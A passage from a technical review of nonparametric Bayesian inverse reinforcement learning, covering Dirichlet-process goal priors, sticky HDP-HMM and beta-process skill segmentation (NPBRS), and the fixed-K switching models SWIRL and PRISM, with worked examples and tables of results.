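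The odds are about 590,000 to 1 against two particular lists having produced four paths each, compared with one particular list having produced all eight, because the split is unlikely and the choice of a second list lowers the probability further.

Eight paths are still enough to overcome these odds if each is at least 5.3 times as probable under its own list as under the shared one. Setting α to 1 would raise the expected number of lists from 1.04 to 2.7 but lower this threshold only to 3.1. In some jobs α matters even less. A path has zero probability under a list containing an item that the path misses, so if no item is on all eight paths, a single list is impossible whatever the value of α. Nakahashi and colleagues report results for only one value of α, so their experiment does not show how much the model's match with people depends on it.

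The model was given all 63 candidate lists from the start, so only the number in use was left open. The order of the subgoals was also effectively fixed, because workers could move up, left or right but never down, and so always passed the rows in the same order. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) deals with the harder case where there are too many possible goals to list.

### Finding actions without a planner

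Nakahashi and colleagues took the idea of a Dirichlet process over sequences from *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action* (Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015). That model divides a stream of small motions, such as reaching, grasping and turning, into meaningful actions, such as opening a door. The Chinese restaurant process determines whether the next action is new or repeats an earlier one. A new action is a random string of motions. Shorter strings are more probable, but a string can be any length, so the set of possible actions is infinite.

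Buchsbaum and colleagues used video clips of 12 motions with a bottle, such as wiping it, shaking it and blowing into it. They combined these into four arbitrary actions of three motions each, then made a 23-minute video in which each action appeared 90 times. The only clue to where an action ended was that the motions within it always occurred together.

After watching the video, 43 students pressed a key at the end of each action in a new sequence. On average, 50% of the boundaries they marked were correct, compared with 33% by chance. They found 43% of the true boundaries. Only 21 of the 43 students individually did significantly better than chance. In an online version, Buchsbaum and colleagues kept only the boundaries that unusually many participants had marked, and 77% of these were correct.

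The model never put a boundary in the wrong place, but it received a list of motions rather than a video and did not have to press a key in time. With a strong preference for short actions, it recovered all four actions perfectly for every tested α from 1 to 50. At α = 50, the expected number of different actions in a sequence of 360 is about 105 under the prior. The actions repeated often enough in the data to outweigh this prior, but eight warehouse paths provide far less evidence.

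In a second experiment, other students rated three-motion sequences after watching a video. They rated the true actions as more familiar and coherent than other sequences, and as more likely to make the bottle play a hidden musical sound. The actions in one group's video were non-actions in the other's, so the ratings came from the statistics of the video, not from the motions themselves. In later experiments, visible effects also influenced where people divided the sequence.

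This model has no planner, so it does not represent how efficient a route is. In the warehouse, it would have to learn a separate sequence of moves to item 5 from each starting point. Nakahashi and colleagues' model needs only the list [5], because the planner computes the moves.

### Choosing subgoals for efficiency

Nakahashi and colleagues point out a limitation of their model. A Dirichlet process makes a list more probable the more often workers have used it, but people choose subgoals partly for efficiency. Suppose someone can collect either item 1 or item 3 and has chosen each equally often. The Dirichlet process gives them equal probability on the next trip, even if that trip starts beside item 1. The warehouse experiment could not reveal this problem because a scheduler chose the lists.

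They suggest replacing the Dirichlet process over lists with a grammar, a set of rules that build sequences from smaller parts. One candidate, the adaptor grammar, stores the parts it has built and reuses them in proportion to past use. If [2, 5] had been common, the grammar could reuse the pair in a longer list such as [2, 5, 8], whereas the original model treats the two lists as unrelated.

*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to testing both ideas on people who observe others. Its grammar combines simple goals with "and", "or" and "then". An agent considers every sequence of subgoals that would satisfy its desire, and chooses among them by applying the softmax rule to each sequence's reward minus its cost. If item 1 is two steps nearer than item 3, each step has a cost of one unit and β = 1, an agent who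 wants either item chooses item 1 about 88% of the time.

Thirty-three people looked at 19 pictures of an agent's routes and rated three possible desires for each. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings, compared with 0.80 for a version that only checked whether the route satisfied the desire. In one picture, the agent visited A and then C. People rated "A then C" higher than "A and C", as the full model predicted. An agent who wanted both in any order could equally well have gone to C first, so "A and C" gives the observed order a probability of only one half.

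The simpler version ignores both how the agent chooses subgoals and how efficiently it moves, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Participants also rated only the three desires that the full model considered most probable. Because the prior penalises long expressions instead of rewarding reuse, the study does not test the Dirichlet-process part of an adaptor grammar.

The grammar also changes what counts as one goal. The warehouse job with lists [1] and [3] has two goals in Nakahashi and colleagues' model, but a single desire, "1 or 3", in the grammar-based model. People could agree on what the workers will do next and still count different numbers of goals.

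Evidence on reuse comes from *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), which analysed programs that 171 people wrote to guide a robot through ten puzzles. Participants could store a series of moves as a subroutine and use it again. In one puzzle, 59 people wrote a program that used one subroutine three times. Only one person wrote a program of the same length that used its subroutine twice, although that program needed 15 steps instead of 18.

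An adaptor grammar based on the Dirichlet process predicted the programs better than a preference for few steps did, but a model combining the two did best. The combined model scored 25,680 on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters (lower is better), compared with 26,987 for the grammar alone and 31,769 for step count alone. This supports Nakahashi and colleagues' view that reuse is only part of the explanation.

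Efficiency can also include the effort of planning. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022), Correa, Ho and colleagues studied how 806 people chose subgoals in 30 networks of connected places. Among theories of what subgoals are for, the one that best matched their choices was that people balance the length of the route against the work of planning it. A simple rule of choosing places that lie on many shortest paths matched even better. These subgoals are hard for an observer to detect because they rarely require a detour.

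Two other studies test related priors. Ho, Sanborn and colleagues (2018), in *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction*, asked 77 people to reconstruct the program behind another agent's moves. A preference for the shortest program did not explain the participants' answers. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, studied how people learn melodies, which does not involve inferring goals. Their best model uses a hierarchical Pitman–Yor process to store reusable patterns both within a melody and across melodies. It also has a limited capacity to search for patterns, so the order in which people hear melodies affects what they learn, contrary to exchangeability.

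None of these later experiments asked people how many goals an agent had. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), participants saw someone start to rearrange building blocks and chose between two possible final arrangements. Research on social groups uses priors closer to DPM-BIRL's. *Social structure learning in human anterior insula* models people as sorting others into groups by their choices, with a Chinese restaurant process as the prior. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* uses a Dirichlet-process mixture in which members of a group tend to have similar utility functions. Both models leave the number of groups open, but they group people rather than the several goals one person can have.

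## Reward functions that recur across demonstrations

Deliveries in Nakahashi and colleagues' warehouse can share a complete list of subgoals, but their model treats two different lists as unrelated even when they have a subgoal in common. Many activities reuse individual goals in different combinations. On Monday a driver might hurry along the motorway and then look for a parking space. On Tuesday the road is icy, so the driver keeps well clear of other cars and then looks for a parking space again. A program should learn the parking goal from both drives.

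DPM-BIRL gives each drive a single reward function, so it cannot represent a change of goal within a drive. BNIRL lets drives share subgoals but ignores the order of the actions. ddBNIRL-T accounts for time, but its prior does little to encourage reusing a goal that returns hours later. Models from 2014 and 2015 let reward functions persist within a drive and draw them from a list that all drives share and that can keep growing.

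### Switching between goals

These models build on the hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence whose cause changes over time and is invisible to the observer. Here the hidden cause of action t is the current goal zₜ. The model has a table of transition probabilities, in which π(j, k) is the probability that goal k follows goal j. Each further action multiplies the probability of the demonstration by

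π(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) × P(aₜ | sₜ, reward function of zₜ)

where the second factor is the softmax likelihood. The next goal depends on the current goal but not on any earlier one.

Suppose there are three goals. From one action to the next, the driver keeps the current goal with probability 0.98 and switches to each of the others with probability 0.01. Attributing a single action in the middle of a long stretch to another goal takes two switches, one out and one back, so that action has to be about 9,600 times as probable under the other goal. Attributing ten consecutive actions to another goal also takes only two switches. If each action is three times as probable under that goal, the ten together favour it by about 59,000 to 1, or about 6 to 1 after accounting for the switches. The model can therefore attribute an isolated swerve to the current goal and still detect a lasting change of goal.

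The forward–backward algorithm avoids listing all 3^500 ways to assign three goals to 500 actions. It passes through the sequence once in each direction, combining the probabilities at each action with those at its neighbour. With three goals, this takes about nine multiplications per action in each pass.

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, fit a model of this kind by EM, with the number of reward functions fixed in advance. They let the probabilities of switching between reward functions depend on circumstances. In their example, a driver taking the highway to lunch changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. By learning how features such as the toll affect switching, the model can predict changes of goal in places that no demonstration visited. On simulated and real data, it outperformed Babeş-Vroman and colleagues'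 method, the special case in which the goal never changes during a demonstration. Fixing the number of reward functions is still common in switching models, including the one for animal behaviour in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025).

### The sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process

Giving each goal its own Dirichlet process over the goals that follow it would leave the number of goals open. But these processes would draw reward functions independently from a continuous base distribution, so a goal that follows "hurry" could never be the same as a goal that follows "keep clear".

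The hierarchical Dirichlet process, which Teh and others introduced in 2006, solves this problem with two layers. A top-level Dirichlet process draws an infinite list of reward functions from G0 and gives each a weight wₖ by stick-breaking. Each goal has its own Dirichlet process, with concentration parameter α, which uses this weighted list as its base distribution. Because the list is discrete, every goal's successors come from the same reward functions, though with different probabilities.

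This prior does not favour staying with the current goal. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A Sticky HDP-HMM with Application to Speaker Diarization*, ran into the problem when they divided recordings of meetings by speaker without knowing how many people were present. The model created redundant speakers and switched rapidly among them. Their "sticky" version adds an extra weight λ to the probability that each hidden state follows itself. For goals, the average transition probabilities become

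average of π(j, k) = (αwₖ + λ)/(α + λ) if k = j, and αwₖ/(α + λ) otherwise

The table shows these averages for a driver who is currently keeping clear of other cars, with α = 1.

| Next goal | Popularity | Average probability, λ = 0 | Average probability, λ = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Keep clear | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Find parking | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Any goal not yet seen | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

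If the driver's actual probabilities equal these averages, "keep clear" lasts about 1.4 actions at a time without the extra weight and about 14 with it. Fox and colleagues infer the degree of stickiness from the data, but assume it is the same for every hidden state. In *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model*, Zhou, Gao and Paninski (2020) criticise this prior for tying the strength of persistence to the strength of the prior on transitions, and propose a version that separates the two.

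Stickiness also makes it harder to sample goals one action at a time. If a driver looks for parking in the morning and again in the evening, the sampler may label the two stretches as different goals. Relabelling a single action would add switches in the middle of a stretch, so the sampler rarely does it. Fox and colleagues avoid this by redrawing the whole sequence of labels at once with the forward–backward algorithm. To do so, they cap the number of hidden states above what they expect to need, at 20 for example, although the prior still favours using only a few.

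Surana and Srivastava applied the sticky prior to inverse reinforcement learning in 2014. Surana and Tannenbaum (2015) describe the work in *Vision-Based Autonomous Sensor-Tasking in Uncertain Adversarial Environments*, a report to the US Air Force. The aim was to help surveillance systems predict where people are going, including people who change destination to mislead an observer. In a simulated town, agents moved north, south, east or west towards one of three destinations. Rewards were weighted sums of four features. One feature penalised cells occupied by buildings, and each of the other three had high values near one destination.

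The training data came from agents that switched between destinations. In a run of 5,000 iterations, the sampled reward weights formed three clusters, one for each destination. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a single reward function got stuck at a random point, because no combination of weights explained the data well. The switching model also identified the deceptive behaviour partway through a new path and predicted where the agent would go next, while the single-reward model kept changing its prediction. These results show that it helps to let the goal change, but they don't show that it helps to leave the number of goals open, because Surana and Tannenbaum do not report a comparison with a switching model limited to three goals.

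### A subset of goals for each demonstration

The sticky prior assumes that every demonstration uses the same goals with the same transition probabilities. Ranchod (2017), in *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators*, argues that this is unrealistic when people demonstrate different tasks. In one of his experiments, a person steers a robot arm to make drinks. Making coffee with sugar doesn't require fetching the cocoa, even if cocoa appears often in other demonstrations.

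The beta process gives each demonstration its own subset of a shared, unlimited list. In *Joint modeling of multiple time series via the beta process*, Fox, Hughes and colleagues (2014) use it to find exercises such as squats and jogging in recordings of people's movements. They compare the process to an infinite collection of weighted coins, one for each behaviour. All the coins are tossed once for each recording, which can contain only the behaviours whose coins land heads. The coins' probabilities of heads have a finite sum, so each recording gets a finite number of behaviours. Behaviours whose coins are likely to land heads appear in many recordings.

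As with the Dirichlet process, averaging over the hidden weights gives a rule, called the Indian buffet process. Demonstration i includes an existing goal k with probability mₖ/i, where mₖ is the number of earlier demonstrations that used that goal. The number of new goals it adds follows a Poisson distribution with mean α/i. The table applies this rule after one demonstration of each drink.

| Demonstration | Go to coffee | Go to sugar | Go to cocoa | Go to pot |
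| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee with sugar | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Hot chocolate | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Mocha | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chance of use in a fourth demonstration | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |

With α = 2, the fourth demonstration adds 0.5 new goals on average and has a 39% chance of adding at least one. The expected total number of goals after N demonstrations is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or about 6.8 after 16 demonstrations and 11.3 after 160. This total grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, whereas in the Chinese restaurant process it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of actions. A goal that takes up only a few seconds of every recording is therefore just as popular as one that takes up most of every recording.

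Within a demonstration, a hidden Markov model switches among the chosen goals. Each demonstration has its own transition probabilities, and the prior again gives extra weight to staying with the current goal. The model depends on the order of the actions within each demonstration but not on the order of the demonstrations.

### How NPBRS works

Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris combined this prior with inverse reinforcement learning in 2015. They called their method nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation (NPBRS) and referred to each recurring goal as a skill. Earlier robotics work had used the beta process to find repeated patterns of motion. Ranchod et al. argue that a goal defines a skill better than a motion does, because people can catch a ball using many motions. A robot with a different body can also pursue the same goal, even if it cannot copy the movement. BNIRL restricts a goal to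 one target state, whereas NPBRS can represent a goal such as reaching a flag while avoiding a swamp.

The sampler works as follows:

1. Attribute all the actions to one skill and fit a reward function to them by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
2. Propose a change to the list of skills. A birth creates a skill from a piece of a demonstration, and a death removes a skill. A split divides one skill in two, and a merge combines two.
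3. Fit a reward function to the actions of each skill in the proposal, and solve the decision problem to find the value of every action.
4. Reassign the actions to skills, using the softmax likelihood and the transition probabilities, and refit the reward functions.
5. Accept or reject the proposal according to how well it explains the demonstrations compared with the current list, then return to step 2.

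Fox and colleagues designed the split and merge moves to change many recordings at once. Without these moves, a sampler that had merged two skills in all 16 demonstrations would have to separate them one demonstration at a time. Birth and death moves add and remove skills that appear in only one recording. In NPBRS, each of these proposals takes a lot of computation because it requires solving several inverse reinforcement learning problems.

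### Driving and flying

Ranchod tested NPBRS on two simulated tasks, each with three reward functions and 16 demonstrations. In the driving task, a car moved faster than the other traffic on a three-lane highway. One reward function gave 500 points for hitting a car. The other two gave −500 points for a collision and 10 points for being in the right-hand lane or the left-hand lane, respectively. Ranchod trained an optimal agent for each reward function, then generated demonstrations by switching between agents with 2% probability at each step. In the other task, a quadcopter flew down a corridor of hoops and switched between flying through them and avoiding them near the ceiling or near the ground.

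The table gives averages over ten runs, with demonstrations of 500 steps. The subgoal method uses the same prior and sampler as NPBRS, but each of its reward functions rewards only one state.

| Task and method | Reward | Switches per demonstration | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving: expert | 39,093 | 7.1 | 3 |
| Driving: NPBRS | 37,832 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| Driving: single-state subgoals | −5,660 | 45.1 | 3.4 |
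| Driving: one reward function | −14,453 | 0 | 1 |
| Quadcopter: expert | 82,616 | 6.8 | 3 |
| Quadcopter: NPBRS | 79,501 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Quadcopter: single-state subgoals | −30,045 | 89.0 | 2.6 |
| Quadcopter: one reward function | 139 | 0 | 1 |

NPBRS earned about 97% of the expert's reward in the driving task and 96% in the quadcopter task. Single-state subgoals did badly because the other cars and the hoops appeared at random. An agent cannot bring about one exact arrangement of traffic, and a reward for reaching it would not represent the goal of avoiding collisions in every other one.

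The reward scores measure how well each skill reproduces behaviour, not how well a program would drive by itself. Ranchod had the learned skills follow the switches inferred from the demonstrations, and scored them with the expert's true reward function at each moment. A program on a new road would also have to decide when to switch skills.

The beta process's main advantage over the sticky prior is that it can give each demonstration its own subset of skills, but the tasks barely test this. With seven random switches among three skills, about 98% of demonstrations would include all three. The results also don't show that leaving the number of reward functions open works better than fixing it at K = 3, because the only baseline with a fixed number had a single reward function.

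### Too many skills but good control

NPBRS inferred more than twice as many skills as the expert had, but Ranchod found that the extra ones were mostly duplicates. In one driving segmentation, three inferred skills all corresponded to driving in the right lane. His explanation is that many reward functions can account for the same behaviour, so the method may find several for one skill.

Duplicates do little harm to control because they lead to nearly the same actions. If the program uses one right-lane skill on Monday's drive and another on Tuesday's, the car stays in the right lane on both. The main drawback is that each copy learns from fewer actions. Merging two real goals is much worse, as in the earlier motorway example. The single-state method had the opposite problem to NPBRS. Its counts of 3.4 and 2.6 were close to the truth, but its skills were useless.

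Fox and colleagues made a similar distinction for speakers. Redundant hidden states need not matter when averaging over models for prediction, but they do matter when counting the speakers. A user of NPBRS could rely on its skills to drive a car, but should not conclude that the driver had eight different goals.

Ranchod's explanation is probably incomplete. If two reward functions predict exactly the same actions, adding the second does not make the demonstrations any more probable, and the prior favours leaving it out. A converged sampler should therefore tend to merge them. The extra skills may have remained because the 40-minute runs were too short for the sampler to converge. Another possible cause is that NPBRS fits a reward function to each proposed skill instead of averaging over G0. Two reward functions fitted to different stretches of the same behaviour can each overfit their own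 stretch, which makes an unnecessary split look worthwhile.

Further runs suggest that the number of inferred skills depends partly on the search. When Ranchod returned to the same tasks, NPBRS averaged 9.5 skills for driving, up from 7.8, and 6 for the quadcopter, down from 8.2. The rewards were nearly the same, at 37,554 for driving and 79,488 for the quadcopter. Theorems about Dirichlet-process mixtures give separate reasons to distrust inferred numbers of clusters.

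In these further runs, Ranchod tested NPBRS without giving it the rules of the environment, so it had to learn them from the demonstrations. In the quadcopter task, the learned rules got the next state entirely right less than half the time, but NPBRS still earned 78,235. Wrong predictions often had most of the details right, and the skills were different enough to tell apart anyway.

NPBRS overestimated the number of skills even more in continuous tasks. It found 12 for a boat with 3 skills and 15.4 for a simulated robot arm with 5. Learned rules also hurt performance more in the robot-arm task, where they reduced the reward from 62,314 to 22,112.

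### Making drinks

The drinks experiment used a real robot and eight demonstrations: three of coffee with sugar, three of hot chocolate and two of mocha. A person controlled the arm with 16 keyboard commands, each of which moved a joint by five degrees or opened or closed the gripper. Ranchod labelled seven skills by hand for comparison, including moving to each ingredient, pouring, and opening and closing the gripper.

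NPBRS combined each gripper action with the movement that followed instead of finding separate skills for the gripper, so it found two versions of moving to each ingredient, one with the gripper open and one with it closed. This is a reasonable description of the task, and it shows that the number of skills depends on how finely one divides an activity as well as on how accurate the inference is.

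The method also consistently inserted a trip to the coffee between the cocoa and the sugar. When the researchers tried the skills on the robot, this detour was necessary. Starting from the cocoa, the skill for reaching the sugar did nothing, possibly because the sugar was too far away for the planner to detect any reward. In that case, the extra goal made up for a limitation of the planner and did not reflect anything the demonstrator wanted.

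Even so, the skills reduced the number of commands a person needed, from 336 basic commands to 16 for a mocha and from 203 to 10 for coffee with sugar.

### Neural skills and a tuned K

*Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues, 2022) compares a model that leaves the number of skills open with versions of the same model that fix the number, K, at a range of values. The work on NPBRS lacks this comparison. However, the skills are policies, not reward functions. Each skill has a neural network that chooses actions, and another network gives the probability that the skill ends in each state. The model imitates the demonstrator without inferring what the demonstrator wants.

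When a skill ends, the model draws the next one from a distribution shared by all the demonstrations. A stick-breaking prior spreads this distribution over infinitely many skills. Villecroze and colleagues use variational inference instead of sampling from the posterior. They choose a simpler family of distributions and adjust its parameters by gradient steps until it approximates the posterior well.

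A program cannot train infinitely many networks, so this one starts with K networks and adds more during training. At regular intervals, it measures the fraction of recorded actions that each skill explains best. If every skill's fraction is at least δ/K, where δ is a constant below 1, the program adds another skill. If K = 4 and δ = 0.4, for example, the threshold is 0.1. The program would then add a fifth skill if the fractions were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but not if they were 0.45, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, because one skill is hardly used.

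Early versions sometimes got stuck with too few skills, so the training objective also includes a bonus for using the skills equally. Equal use causes the program to add another skill, so the final number of skills depends on δ and the size of the bonus as well as on the prior. Villecroze and colleagues kept the same bonus settings in all their experiments, which is some evidence that they had not just replaced tuning K with tuning another setting.

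In the first test, an agent saw a message and had to repeat it four steps later, when it was no longer visible. This requires a separate skill for each possible message. The method found enough skills. Its rule is expected to leave one spare skill, and the method never left more than two.

Villecroze and colleagues then learned skills from expert play in several Atari games and gave them to a new agent as extra actions. In every game except *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, the agent scored about as well when the number of skills was left open as it did with the best fixed number, K. They also added the prior to an existing skill-discovery method called CompILE, which matched its best fixed-K results in every game except *Alien* and *Chopper Command*. The number of skills found was usually close to the smallest K that gave the best performance. Leaving the number open removed the need to train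 a separate model for each candidate K, but it did not produce better skills than a well-chosen K.

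## Recent models that fix the number of goals

Villecroze and colleagues had to add networks during training to leave the number of skills open. SWIRL (2025) and PRISM (2026) avoid this by having the researcher set the number of goals, K. Like the sticky and beta-process models, they infer goals that change partway through a recording. Both papers use the same recordings of ten thirsty mice moving freely through a dark maze for seven hours. The maze has 127 nodes (junctions and dead ends), and a water port at one dead end gives water at most once every 90 seconds.

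### SWIRL

Ke and colleagues present SWIRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. It is a hidden Markov model in which the next goal depends on the current goal and the current state:

P(next goal = k | current goal = j, current state = s)

In SWIRL, as in Nguyen and colleagues' earlier model, the chance of changing goals can depend on where the mouse is. For example, a mouse looking for water can be likely to change goals at the water port and unlikely to do so halfway there. SWIRL also lets the reward depend on where the mouse has just been. Arriving at the port can then have a high reward and staying there a low one, which makes sense if the port has just run out of water. To do this, Ke and colleagues treat the last L positions as a single state, usually with L = 2.

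The model is fitted by EM. Each iteration solves the decision problem for each of the K reward functions and runs the forward–backward algorithm to find the probability of each goal at each moment. It then adjusts the reward functions and switching probabilities by gradient steps. With L = 2, a fit takes 50 to 100 iterations, or 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

In a simulated test, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid alternated between going home and visiting a water port. All the versions of the model that switched between two goals predicted held-out data better than a single reward function did, but only the version with both kinds of history dependence recovered the reward functions accurately.

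For the real maze, Ke and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 moves and set K = 3. The goals SWIRL inferred were reaching the water, returning to the entrance and exploring, although it was not given the location of the water port or the entrance. Under the exploring goal, the inferred reward for a mouse at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1.

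A second data set came from mice wandering in an empty arena with no reward from the experimenters. It had 159 trajectories, each a sequence of 300 short behaviours such as grooming or sniffing. The state was the current behaviour and the action was the next one. With K = 5, two goals that favoured pausing became more common later in the recordings, which fits earlier findings that the mice slow down. The reward functions of two other goals had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with dopamine levels in the mice's brains. SWIRL did not use the dopamine measurements, so these moderate correlations are some independent evidence that those two goals are real.

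### PRISM

A mouse may give up on a goal because it is tired or has failed several times, and its current position does not reveal this. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the switching probabilities with a recurrent neural network, which reads a recording step by step and keeps a running summary of it. At each step t, the network gives every goal k a weight fₖ(t), and the weights add up to one. The program combines these weights with the softmax likelihood of the recorded action:

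P(goal k at step t) ∝ fₖ(t) × P(aₜ | sₜ, Rₖ)

The table shows an example in which a mouse turns left at a junction.

| | Water | Home | Explore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight from the network | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability of turning left under this goal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the goal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Sheng and colleagues also fit their model by EM. Write wₜₖ for the probability in the last row. Each iteration then looks for the network and reward functions that maximise

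∑ₜ ∑ₖ wₜₖ log fₖ(t) + ∑ₖ ∑ₜ wₜₖ log P(aₜ | sₜ, Rₖ)

The first part depends only on the network, so the program can train it separately to predict the goal probabilities. The second part is a sum of K terms, one for each reward function. Each term is an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem with weighted data. In the example, the left turn counts as 0.6 of an observation when fitting the "home" reward function and 0.3 when fitting "water".

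These problems can be solved directly because the softmax rule can be inverted to convert choice probabilities into differences in value. Suppose that, after weighting, mice heading home turn left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. With β = 1, turning left must then be worth ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 more than turning right. Comparisons like this at every node give equations that the program can solve for the rewards by least squares.

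A fixed K makes this arrangement convenient because each of the network's K outputs stays paired with one reward function throughout training. If the number of goals could change, the program would have to add or remove outputs and retrain the network each time. The restaurant rule would also make the steps depend on one another, because moving one action to a different cluster changes the cluster sizes that determine where the next action goes. PRISM can compute the goal probabilities at each step separately once it has the network's outputs.

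SWIRL's objective also separates the switching probabilities from the reward functions, but PRISM doesn't need the forward–backward algorithm, so the computation for assigning goals grows with K instead of K². This saves little time in the maze, where assigning goals takes 0.03 seconds of a 1.92-second iteration and solving the three reward problems takes 1.80 seconds. A complete fit takes about 140 iterations, or five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor.

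The simplification also means that PRISM cannot use later actions to reinterpret earlier ones, because its recurrent network only receives information from the past. If a mouse walks down a corridor that leads to several places and then drinks, SWIRL can use the drinking to infer that the mouse was already looking for water in the corridor. PRISM's goals can also switch rapidly from step to step. For the maze, Sheng and colleagues added two penalties on rapid changes, which have a similar effect to the sticky prior's extra weight on staying with the current goal.

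They first tested PRISM on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. Each time the agent ran into a barrier, its chance of giving up rose by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. PRISM had the best held-out score. Sheng and colleagues also say that it recovered the agent's values most accurately under both goals, but their own results only partly support this:

| Method | Error, reaching the target | Error, giving up |
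| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, K = 2 | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| Markov-chain switching, K = 2 | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Single reward function | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

The single reward function was more accurate for the first goal. PRISM's lead over the Markov-chain model is well within the variation between runs for that goal, and only slightly larger than the variation for giving up.

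In the maze, PRISM found the same three kinds of goal as SWIRL. The researchers then applied it to BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. They used an image-recognition network and a clustering algorithm to reduce the video frames to 2,048 states and the arm's movements to 32 actions. With K = 4, the goals corresponded to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. These descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations of the segments, which they did not score against human labels.

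### Choosing K on held-out data

Adding goals never worsens the best possible fit to the training data, so that fit cannot show how many goals to use. Researchers usually fit the model to part of the data with each candidate number of goals, K, and compute the probability of the rest. Extra goals that only fit noise should not raise this probability. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the trajectories into five groups, holds out each group in turn and averages the five scores.

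The table gives PRISM's held-out scores as the average log-probability per action. Higher is better, and a score of −0.65 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.52.

| K | Mouse maze | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Neither column peaks, so choosing the best score would mean using at least six goals. Sheng and colleagues instead chose K = 3 for the maze. They argue that the scores level off from K = 4, that the task has only two explicit aims, water and home, and that K = 3 allows a comparison with SWIRL. For the robot arm they chose K = 4, because five or more goals made the segments too short to interpret.

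The levelling off in the maze is less clear than it sounds. Going from four goals to five adds only 0.04 to the log-likelihood per move, but over the roughly 23,800 moves in each held-out group, the fifth goal makes the data about 10^428 times as probable. The choice of K = 3 therefore rests on what the researchers find interpretable and already know about the task.

Ke and colleagues similarly reported K = 3 goals in the maze, although the score of their best model levelled off only beyond K = 4. They tried K from 2 to 5 and found that adding a fourth goal mostly split exploring into two goals with similar reward functions, so they kept three for simplicity. In the empty arena, they used K = 5 because the held-out score levelled off there.

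A more serious problem with PRISM's scores is that, in the grid and maze experiments, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse is about to take. If the held-out score uses the resulting goal weights, as the model's likelihood does, it does not measure prediction. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one goal that gives left a probability of 90% and another that gives right a probability of 90%. A network that receives the turn as input can put all its weight on the matching goal, and the model will score 0.9 whichever way the mouse goes. A prediction made without that input would score 0.5.

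More goals make such matches easier, so the score could keep rising with K even if the mice had only one goal. This problem may also explain some of PRISM's lead over SWIRL in the maze (−0.65 versus −0.73), because SWIRL predicts each action from earlier ones and so avoids it. Giving PRISM's network only the current state and the previous action would make the comparison fair.

### Counting the reward problems

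Fitting a model for every number of goals K from 1 to 8 means fitting 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 reward functions, and five-fold cross-validation raises this to 180. A nonparametric run avoids the search over K, but it has to solve a decision problem whenever it proposes a reward function.

In the table, each update or proposal of a reward function counts as one problem. The counts assume 238 trajectories, 140 iterations per EM fit, and a DPM-BIRL sampler with α = 1 and four clusters. The sampler updates four reward functions per round. As before, it also tries about one new reward function per round with Choi and Kim's proposal method, and up to one per trajectory with a direct Gibbs step.

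| Procedure | Problems per round | Rounds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EM, K = 3 only | 3 | 140 | 420 |
| EM, K = 1 to 8 | 36 | 140 | 5,040 |
| EM, K = 1 to 8, five-fold | 180 | 140 | 25,200 |
| Sampler with proposals | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Sampler with proposals, longer run | 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Sampler with direct steps | up to 242 | 1,000 | up to 242,000 |

The problems differ in difficulty, since EM solves inverse problems here while the sampler only works out the best actions for a given reward function. DPM-BIRL also can't change goals within a trajectory. Still, by this count, a single nonparametric run does not necessarily take less computation than a search over K. Fixing K saves the most time when the researcher already knows the right value. At PRISM's speed in the maze, fitting K = 3 once takes about 4.5 minutes, trying all eight values takes 53 minutes, and trying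 them with five-fold cross-validation takes 4.4 hours.

The search over K is also easy to spread across machines because the fits are independent, whereas a sampler has to run its rounds in order. Katupilla and Lakshminath speed up each round by updating the trajectories' assignments in parallel, treating them as independent once the reward functions are known. Under the restaurant rule this is only approximately true, because each assignment changes the cluster sizes. The independence would be exact if the sampler also stored each cluster's share of the probability, as in stick-breaking.

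### What a fixed K gives up

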